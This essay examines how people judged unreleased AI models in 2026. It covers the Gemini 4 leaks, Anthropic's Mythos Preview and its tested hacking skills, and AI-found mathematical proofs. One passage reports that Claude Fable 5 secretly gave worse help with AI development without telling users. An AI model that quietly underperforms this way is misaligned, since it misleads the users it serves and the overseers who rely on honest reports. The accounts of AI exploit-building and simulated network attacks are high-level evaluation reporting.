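Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast and cheap model, on 2 September 2026. About two weeks later, users of Arena, the comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena, noticed that a model labelled "gemini-3.8-flash" was much better than the one they knew. They posted results from one-prompt tests, including a drawing of a cat, a 3D pagoda built in eight minutes and a helicopter page that took about ten. Many concluded that the model was Google's next flagship. 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Pro疑似泄露，“AI减速”又成空话* (2026) reports that a leaked chart of supposed test scores then circulated, along with a screenshot from a user who claimed to have reached the model's internal systems.

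Some news sites repeated the scores with little caution. 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Gemini 4 Pro偷跑上线！碾压Astra和Fable* claimed in its headline that the model had crushed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, and qualified this only by saying that it would be the strongest AI on Earth if the chart was right. There were already good reasons to doubt the chart. 虎嗅网 noted that it did not fully agree with the screenshot, that nobody at Google or Arena had confirmed either, and that its scores for Astra differed from the official ones. A reader could have checked the Astra scores in a few minutes.

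On 30 September Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the real flagship, and Google later published a fuller table of results. The leaks can therefore be compared with the product:

| | Leaked in September | Published later |
|---|---|---|
| Score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash on DeepSWE | 15.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Lead over GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE | nearly 2 points | at least 3.7 points |
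| Text the model can handle at once | over 10 million tokens | 1 million tokens |

The published DeepSWE figures for Argon and its rivals come from Actu Alt Plus' *Gemini 4 Argon benchmark* (2026), the score for 3.8 Flash from Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, and the token limit from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*. The chart overstated both Argon's and Astra's scores, but Astra's by more, so it understated Argon's lead.

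The model's code name, Argon, was one detail that the leaks got right. 新浪网's *谷歌最强AI模型* (2026) had reported it on 18 September, and it also appeared in the screenshot. A correct code name does not confirm the rest of the screenshot, because a person who invents a leak can include a true rumour. The screenshot's token limit was wrong by a factor of ten.

The users who tried the model had good grounds for guessing, correctly, that it was a new flagship, although Google may have changed it before release. They had a known model to compare it with, and the difference was large enough to see in a few tries. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon scored 12 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash on the company's index.

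They were much less reliable about how it compared with its strongest rivals. 凤凰网's *Gemini 4 Pro全新曝光，实测碾压Opus 5.5* (2026) said on 27 September that the model had crushed Claude Opus 5.5, partly because it had made a smoother simulation of a seaplane taking off. By then users had found further checkpoints, including one called "barium-b", so people comparing notes may have used different models without realising it. On Artificial Analysis's index, Argon only equalled Astra and ranked below Opus 5.5. It overtook Opus 5.5 in Arena's text ranking, by 1525 points to 1509, according to *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026), but a 16-point lead means winning only about 52% of contests.

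The choice of tasks probably contributed to the exaggeration. People post pictures, 3D scenes and games because others can judge them at a glance, and Google had worked on this kind of output. When Argon became generally available, Willison (2026), in *pelican-riding-a-bicycle*, found its pelicans excellent, "as expected", because Google was the only company whose staff he knew had invested in SVG drawing. In Google's own table, Argon came first in 14 of 19 tests but only third on average in coding, behind Opus 5.5 and Astra, so an impressive pagoda demo could have badly misled somebody who wanted help with programming.

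### What people notice in real work

Informal use can also reveal weaknesses that benchmark scores don't show. On the day Google announced Argon, Bloomberg reported that some employees thought Gemini 4 did not always perform as well in practice as it did on benchmarks and struggled with some programming tasks, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌反击！Gemini 4 Argon性能比肩Astra，成本仅60%* (2026). The employees were unnamed, but later results were consistent with their impressions. In November, Argon was second in Arena's text ranking but only eleventh in its ranking for agents, which carry out tasks with tools.

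Companies that build products on a model have a reason to find such weaknesses early. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how four of them spent several days testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, ran its own legal benchmark and asked experienced lawyers to try the model. Engineers at Lovable, whose product builds apps from written descriptions, ran benchmarks and did what they call "vibe checks", building apps to get a feel for where a model is stronger and where it breaks.

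Some of what they noticed would be hard to put into a benchmark. Paulo Arruda, an engineer at Shopify, asked the model to move an item from one page to another menu. It did this and added many details he had not requested but was glad to have. Such impressions are also hard to generalise, since a different engineer might have been annoyed that the model did more than it was told.

A developer at bolt.new, another app-building company, had a faulty chart that the previous model had failed to fix in more than five attempts. Opus 4.6 found the cause on its first attempt. After five failures, someone with no prior idea of the old model's success rate should give its next attempt about a 1 in 7 chance of success. The new model's immediate success is therefore some evidence of improvement, and the comparison used a real problem that nobody had designed to make the model look good. But the developer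 may have learned to describe the fault better during the failed attempts, and Anthropic chose this story from all its customers' feedback.

Anthropic published the article to promote its model, and the article contains almost no specific complaints, though it mentions that not all the feedback was glowing. The testers presumably learned much more than readers did. A company that knows its hardest cases, and has watched earlier models fail on them, can learn a lot from three days of informal testing.

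### Turning a demonstration into a test

Most of these demonstrations could have provided much better evidence at little extra cost. Castillo's study, which cost about $80, used the same kind of picture as Willison's joke, but Castillo fixed the prompts in advance and published every result. When a model returned a file that did not display, he let it try again and recorded the retry, which happened only 11 times. If he had instead kept asking for pelicans until he got a good one, the same models could have looked far better or far worse.

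A test is more convincing if the tester fixes the tasks before seeing any answers. Gates had chosen biology in advance, so he could not switch to chemistry if the model did badly. Lemoine chose each question after reading the previous answer, so he could follow the conversation wherever it became most moving. Exploring freely like this is a good way to discover what to test, but the test itself needs new examples. After the model drew a unicorn, the Microsoft researchers could have listed 50 other animals, asked it to draw them all, and counted how many a stranger could recognise.

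Comparisons should be blind, because people who think they are seeing a new flagship model's work will judge it more kindly. Suppose an engineer takes ten jobs from last month's work, gives each to the old and the new model, and has a colleague hide which model produced each answer. If the models were equally good, there would be only about a 1% chance that the engineer would prefer the new one on nine or more jobs. The test takes an afternoon and measures performance on the engineer's own work, which no public benchmark does.

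When several people test a model, they should write down their opinions before they talk. The bolt.new team avoided sharing early impressions so that they would not bias each other. Five people independently preferring the new model is much stronger evidence than one person posting an enthusiastic message and four colleagues agreeing with it. Arena's votes have this advantage too, since voters see neither the models' names nor other people's choices. Reactions to the screenshots that spread from the site in September lacked it, because everyone who saw them already knew which picture was supposed to be from Gemini 4.

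Testers need to know which version of the model they used and to repeat at least some of the tasks on the released version. Anthropic's early customers used a research model that the company could still change in response to their comments, and the public GPT-4 drew worse unicorns than the version tested in the Microsoft paper. A tester who has kept the prompts can rerun them on release day and learn within an hour whether the earlier impression still holds.

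## The reaction to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Hardly anyone who gave an opinion on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had been able to use it. Anthropic had shared the model with a few dozen organisations and published a long account of how well it could break into software. Central bankers, investors and security researchers had to decide how much of that account to believe, and many gave their views publicly. Independent test results followed within weeks, so we can compare those views with the results.

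### The leak and the announcement

The public first heard of Mythos by accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. The company's publishing software made files public by default, and nobody had changed the setting. One file, a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned of a coming wave of models that would exploit software flaws faster than defenders could fix them. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers and called it a step change.

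The leaked document was a draft announcement, so it showed what Anthropic planned to claim and was no more reliable than the finished version would be, although people often trust leaks more because nobody meant them to be seen. One useful detail in the draft was that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

Anthropic formally announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme in which 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations would also get access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it had better safeguards.

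In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. Anthropic claimed a leap in both finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. It said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best:

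| Anthropic's test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Less serious crashes, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete takeovers of a program, in the same test | 0 | 10 |

Outsiders could check very little of what Anthropic reported at the time. More than 99% of the reported vulnerabilities were still unfixed, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same code. When Anthropic later publishes a report, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company already had that report in April. The hash prevents Anthropic from inventing a discovery afterwards,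 but it does not show how serious the flaw is or how many attempts it took to find.

Anthropic also asked contractors to check 198 of the model's vulnerability reports, and they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if the remaining reports were as accurate, there would be more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities. But Anthropic sent its contractors the vulnerabilities that looked most severe, and a model that rates those correctly may still overstate the severity of minor ones.

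In the post, Carlini and colleagues were more careful about cost. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $50. They warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because the whole search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The search also produced several dozen other findings.

### Banks, officials and markets

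American officials reacted before anyone outside Anthropic had published a test of the model. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest US banks to make sure they were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). They called the meeting at short notice, though many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting that Friday.

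The following week Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Reuters, *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, 2026). Mythos then dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where officials had expected to discuss the Middle East and government debt.

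JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley were already using Claude Mythos Preview, and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said it showed "a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". Most European regulators, however, had been unable to test it, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). A Europe-based executive at a big bank told the Financial Times, which wrote the article, that the matter was obviously serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was too early to know.

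A regulator who thought there was only a 10% chance that Anthropic's claims were right would still have had good reason to call one of these meetings, because a meeting takes little effort and banks would need time to repair their systems. The meetings therefore should not all be treated as expert confirmation of the claims. Bailey's remark fits this reading, since he spoke only of what Anthropic might have found.

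Two weeks after the announcement, a group convened by the Bank of England declared British finance "prepared" for the new risks, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The group was judging its own industry and had an obvious reason to reassure customers. Bailey was still worried in late August, when he wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bankers that new AI models were a growing threat to financial stability (Vasques, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, 2026).

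Investors had reacted even earlier, on the day after the leak. Shares in the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each fell more than 5%, and Tenable's fell 8.3%. The bank Berenberg called the sell-off harsh, according to Sharecast News' *US cybersecurity stocks slide on leaked details of new Anthropic AI model* (2026). It argued that a tool for finding flaws in code competes with only a small part of the security industry, most of which protects systems while they are running.

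Shares fell again on 9 April, when an index of American software companies lost 3.1%. Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026) attributed the fall to Mythos. But *Software stocks selloff* (2026) also mentions a new model from Meta, new Anthropic tools for building agents and comments by the investor Michael Burry, so it is unclear how much of the loss was due to Mythos.

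By June, security shares were at record highs. CrowdStrike had risen 64% in May and Palo Alto Networks 57%. Investors now thought that better hacking tools would make customers buy more protection. "People came to their senses", a managing director at Mizuho Securities said in Advisor Perspectives' *AI Fuels $280 Billion Rally, Earnings Test Looms* (2026). Strong results from Fortinet, another security company, had also encouraged investors.

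Neither the fall in security companies' share prices nor the recovery is good evidence about what Mythos could do. In March and April investors asked whether the model would replace those companies' products, and in May they asked whether it would frighten the companies' customers. An investor could therefore have believed everything in Anthropic's announcement and still lost money by selling security shares.

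### What security experts thought

Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at the Georgia Institute of Technology who had advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, called the announcement "very dramatic" and a public relations success. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, he said a large fraction of cybersecurity professors thought the model was more or less what they had expected. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it was "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world.

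Both accepted that Mythos was a significant advance but doubted that the damage would be as bad as the worst predictions. The damage depends on who gets the model, how quickly companies fix flaws and how well they defend their networks, as well as on the model's abilities. Swire did expect it to become easier to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, and later tests found the clearest improvement in this ability.

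Willison thought the restriction was justified (Willison, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thought the model was probably not as bad as Anthropic said, but admitted that he had not used it and that there was a lot he did not know (Marcus, *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*).

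Claude Mythos Preview reminded many people of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first declined to release in full in 2019 because it feared that people would use it to produce convincing false text in bulk. OpenAI released the full model later that year. *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* (2026) points out that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was OpenAI's research director at the time and insisted that the world needed time to prepare. Companies have since released far more powerful models without the disaster that some people feared.

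In hindsight, OpenAI overrated the danger of GPT-2. That is a reason to be wary when a developer says its model is too dangerous to release, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic's claims, which were of a different kind. OpenAI was guessing what people would do with fluent text, and no laboratory test could settle that. Anthropic mainly claimed that its model could find and exploit particular flaws, which testers with access could check directly.

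### What the AI Security Institute found

AISI was the first independent body to publish such tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

Each challenge tests a separate skill, whereas a real attack on a company requires many steps in sequence. AISI therefore also used "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The same set of runs can make the new model look like a complete break with the past if one counts completed attacks, or like a large improvement on a model that already completed half the steps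 on average if one counts steps.

The simulation was easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and actions that would have set off an alarm had no consequences. Martin compared this to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

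This is a serious limitation when judging whether Mythos endangered a large bank, but it matters much less for a small business that has not updated its software in years. The test also does not show the limit of the model's abilities, because performance was still improving at the token limit. The model failed to complete AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack that equipment.

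### Two models with the same name

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and repeated the simulations. By then it had also tested GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI:

| Completed attacks in 10 attempts | Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Cooling Tower | 0 | 3 | 0 |

AISI reported on two checkpoints that were both called "Mythos Preview", so people could quote AISI correctly and still disagree about whether OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic. Someone who compared GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones with AISI's first report could conclude that it had, while someone who had read about the newer checkpoint could conclude that Anthropic was well ahead.

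The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the older one in three of ten, but ten attempts each are too few to measure the difference precisely. If the nine successes had been divided at random between the two checkpoints' attempts, the newer one would have got six or more about 18% of the time. The successes on Cooling Tower, which no other model had completed, make luck a less likely explanation.

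Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the early checkpoint of Mythos was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. But the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple and Microsoft, had received a stronger version on 7 April. For several weeks, outsiders were therefore relying partly on results from the weaker version, and the careful readers among them underrated the stronger one.

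Saturated benchmarks added to the confusion. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on Cybench and CyberGym, two of the tests that people first used to compare it with GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks were too vaguely worded to solve reliably, so it treats 95% as the top score. Newer, harder tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, later showed a large gap between the two models.

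People also disagreed because they were discussing different abilities. The most memorable figure in the announcement was the thousands of vulnerabilities the model had found, so sceptics asked whether older models could have found them too. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had been most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into exploits and combine those into complete attacks, which was one of the main reasons for the limited release. Evidence that other tools can find the same vulnerabilities does not address that concern.

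### A clear advance in building exploits

Epoch AI treated the two abilities separately. For exploits, it combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, using the same method as its general index of AI abilities. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

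Mythos Preview was an estimated seven months ahead of the trend in April, which means it had the ability that the trend predicted for November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. Even the low end supports Anthropic's claim of an advance, but the estimate also means defenders should have expected other companies' models to reach the same level within about a year. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks that had shown Mythos Preview so far ahead.

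Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at this kind of work. The harder benchmarks support that comparison better than the index alone, where the two models' intervals overlap. Some of the evidence came from Anthropic itself. One of the four tests that contributed most to the jump was Anthropic's own benchmark of attacks on digital contracts, and Epoch AI based Mythos Preview's score of 100% on the company's statement that the model had exploited every vulnerability it tried.

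### An unclear advance in finding flaws

No suitable benchmark existed for finding vulnerabilities, so Epoch AI counted the serious ones publicly recorded by 21 well-known organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the project's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June.

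People were also looking much harder for flaws, which makes the increase hard to interpret. Suppose a company used to run 1,000 searches a month and find 10 flaws, and now runs 3,000 and finds 36. It finds 3.6 times as many flaws, but the number per 100 searches has risen only from 1 to 1.2. The public figures include the number of flaws but not the number of searches. Anthropic had promised $100 million in free usage, and OpenAI was paying for similar work, so the number of searches had surely risen a great deal.

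The model may still have been better. The easiest flaws are usually found first, so a constant number of discoveries per search may itself be a sign of improvement. Settling the question requires a comparison in which both models get the same number of tries.

Anthropic's tests come closest to this. In the April crash test, each model ran once from each of the roughly 7,000 starting points. Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many of the less serious crashes as Opus 4.6, but it took complete control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. In a related June test, Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. These are the company's own results, on a benchmark it doesn't publish, but they fit Epoch AI's conclusion that Mythos Preview advanced more in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

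The partners' accounts were mostly favourable. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers, though the model had not found any new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's as well as Mythos, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI notes that the partners had received free usage and were not neutral.

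### One flaw in curl

The best-known sceptical result came from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that Mythos had found a single vulnerability. The flaw was minor, and according to Epoch AI's review, the scan also produced four false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools.

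Curl is a very hard test because experts had audited it for years and its developers had already used several AI scanners, which would have found many of the flaws that Mythos could find. The result is therefore good evidence that older tools were strong but poor evidence that Mythos was weak, since Mythos could not find flaws that had already been fixed. Stenberg's experience also suggests that older tools were strong. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), worthless AI-written reports gave way to a flood of good ones in about March 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos.

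The post prompted other researchers to look for flaws in curl, though a reader might have concluded from it that almost none were left. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old. The security company AISLE had found six of the 18.

The 25-year-old flaw was already in the code when Mythos scanned it, so the scan missed at least one flaw that other searchers found. This counts against the idea that Mythos was far better than everything else at finding flaws. But a single scan gives only a lower bound on what the model could do. On OpenBSD, Anthropic needed about a thousand runs to get its best result.

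### Who gains from alarm, and who from calm

Anthropic had much to gain if people believed that its model was uniquely powerful. The writer and investor Om Malik argued that the company had named the model, controlled who could use it and shaped the story about it, and that a more transparent account would not serve "the trillion-dollar story" (Malik (2026)). In Anthropic's defence, a company that wanted only publicity could have found a less expensive way to get it than holding back its best product. The leaked draft weakens this defence, because Anthropic gave up less by restricting the model if it was too expensive to sell widely anyway. The company's incentives were also mixed, since it had reasons to find that the same model could not automate its research.

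Swire pointed out that security companies, and security executives at other firms, have good reason to stress the worst case, even if they privately expect something much milder. Martin added that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity. Regulators are in much the same position. People would be far more likely to remember if Bailey had dismissed Mythos before a bank collapsed than if he had warned of an attack that never came.

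Other people benefited from a calm reaction. British banks wanted their customers to feel safe. AISLE, which sells a competing service, begins its account of the six curl flaws by recalling how little Mythos had found (AISLE, 2026). It also claims that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. That may be true, though recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Academics who say they expected a development also look well informed, and few had written their expectations down.

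A statement is almost no evidence if the speaker would have made it whether or not it was true. A security vendor's warning comes close to this. The more useful statements went against the speaker's interest or could have turned out badly. Mythos could have failed AISI's simulations, and AISI published the model's failure on Cooling Tower along with its successes. Mozilla praised Mythos but added that the model had found no new kinds of flaw. Anthropic would embarrass itself if it never published the reports that match its hashes.

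### Release and the autumn's discoveries

Anthropic kept models of this class from the public for only two months. On 9 June it released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and a more restricted version, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Mythos Preview had cost $25 and $125. The lower price is a further sign that cost had been one obstacle to a wide release.

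After the release, the public still could not check the claims that had caused the alarm. Fable 5 refused requests about cybersecurity or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8, so users who tried to test its hacking ability were testing its safeguards or the other model. In its first days, Fable 5 also gave deliberately worse help with building advanced AI without telling users, so anyone who tested it then would have underrated its skill in that field. Anthropic changed this after an outcry, and Fable 5 then told users when a weaker model was answering.

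On hacking tests, Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview. In one set of simulated attacks from the security company Irregular, it completed 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic gradually widened access for professionals, and in October it expanded a programme through which security workers can apply to use its most capable models with fewer restrictions.

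GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and some sceptics pointed out that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. That is a fair argument against the most apocalyptic predictions. It applies less to the stronger version of Mythos, and attackers may need longer than a few weeks to make use of a new tool.

Meanwhile, developers kept finding flaws. Curl's maintainers were so tired of vulnerability reports that they refused to accept any in July. The October release then fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including one they rated high-severity. They had published only two others with that rating since 2021, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). By November, they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, roughly a third of all those fixed in the project's history.

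AI still had much left to discover in curl after the single finding in May. But the 81 vulnerabilities do not confirm the claims about Mythos, since many people were searching with many different tools.

In early November, curl's maintainers got another direct look at Anthropic's work when the company's free scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, one of medium severity and the rest low. Anthropic does not say exactly which model the service uses. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs with no importance for security, three as not bugs at all and one as completely wrong.

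Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing, but only 11% identified a security flaw. That is far below the 89% agreement on severity that Anthropic's contractors had reported in April, though the two figures are hard to compare because the contractors had looked at the most severe findings and curl's maintainers had recently become stricter about what they count as a vulnerability. Still, reporting all 45 findings as new vulnerabilities in curl would have overstated the number by a factor of nine, and maintainers had not checked every item in most of the large totals published in 2026.

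## Proofs and insider accounts from models not yet released

A mathematical proof is easier for outsiders to judge than the scanner's reports on curl, whose maintainers had to read all 45 to find the five that described vulnerabilities. A proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, even without access to the model that found it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all announced mathematical results from unreleased models. Other beliefs about such models are based on what unnamed employees tell reporters, which outsiders can't check, or on what a company decides to do with a model.

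### Two gold medals

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Two days later, Google announced the same result for an advanced version of Gemini. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, the cutoff for a gold medal. In 2022, superforecasters had thought it very unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal level by then. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) describes the models' performance as matching the world's best high-school students.

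Google and OpenAI both published their models' proofs, so any mathematician could check them. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. The problems were new, so the models had probably not seen them in training. But the published proofs don't show how many attempts the models made before producing them.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned at the time that such results depend heavily on the test conditions. He imagined a team leader who gives six students days instead of hours, lets them use computers and talk to each other, and hands in only their best answers. If none are good, the leader quietly withdraws the team. Students who would not have won a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold this way. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result unless the company had disclosed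 its method before the contest.

A model with a 50% chance of solving each of five problems in one attempt will solve all five only about 3% of the time. If it makes six attempts at each problem and can recognise a correct proof, that chance rises to about 92%, though the published proofs could be identical in both cases.

Tao's warning raises doubts about the models' reliability and expense, but not about whether they could solve the problems. This matters because Google gave subscribers a faster version of the same Gemini model in August 2025, and that version reached only bronze level on the Olympiad problems in Google's own tests. OpenAI had said from the start that it would not release a model this good at mathematics for several months.

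### Ten problems that people had already solved

A correct proof can give a false impression of the model that produced it. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. His site had marked the problems as open because he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had published long before. Weil deleted the post.

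The proofs were correct, but the claim that they were new was false, and only somebody who knew the literature could notice that. Checking the proofs' correctness more carefully would not have prevented this mistake. Secrecy did not cause it either, since GPT-5 was already public. Binder describes the ten problems as very obscure, which helps explain how the old solutions had escaped attention.

The October retraction also made it easy to underrate language models by concluding that they could only look up answers. Finding a forgotten paper that solves a problem is useful to a mathematician, though it is a different skill from solving the problem. In May 2026, seven months after the retraction, an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, a well-known open question of Erdős's, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

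### Checking 17 million lines

Nobody could suspect that an old paper already contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend the function to almost all complex numbers, which have the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that *a* = ½ at all the other points. If so, the number of primes up to a large number *x* never differs from a known formula by much more than √*x*.

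Levent Alpöge's proof of 20 November 2026 consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, with a short note in place of an ordinary paper. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, that the note's outline of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Without the code, many experts would probably have dismissed the claim, even though it was correct.

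Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any proof of this kind, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The standard of proof was therefore public before anyone knew whether this proof would meet it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, answers all four:

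| Question | What could go wrong | How volunteers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the real hypothesis? | A changed definition could make the theorem trivial | They used the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had already vetted |
| Does the code compile? | A file could be missing or faulty | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
| Does the code prove that statement? | The theorem could differ slightly from the hypothesis | Two programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
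| Is every step valid? | A bug in Lean could let a false step through | Several separately written programs checked the proof |

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on the university's computers. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He published his scripts so others could repeat the work. He also checked a version of only about 76,000 lines that appeared on 25 November.

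Alpöge's employer and motives no longer matter to whether the proof is right, because the computers would have rejected a false one. A cynic might still discount an employee's praise of the company's model that week, since he announced the proof one day after Anthropic's stock market debut, which Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, calls the most valuable in history.

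Readers can check a written proof once it is public. On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in the proof.

But a Lean check certifies only the formal proof, not any explanation that comes with it. Torres cites a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written one. The Riemann result came with neither a written proof nor an explanation. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 statements it did not prove. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told Golden that he did not yet understand the proof but that a computer is "way pickier than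 I am".

### What the proof does not measure

The Lean check therefore shows that Alpöge and an unreleased Claude model could together prove the Riemann hypothesis. This is a leap in capability by any ordinary standard, and outsiders had not expected it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that a week earlier, Metaculus forecasters had put the date of a proof around 2035. Williams reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

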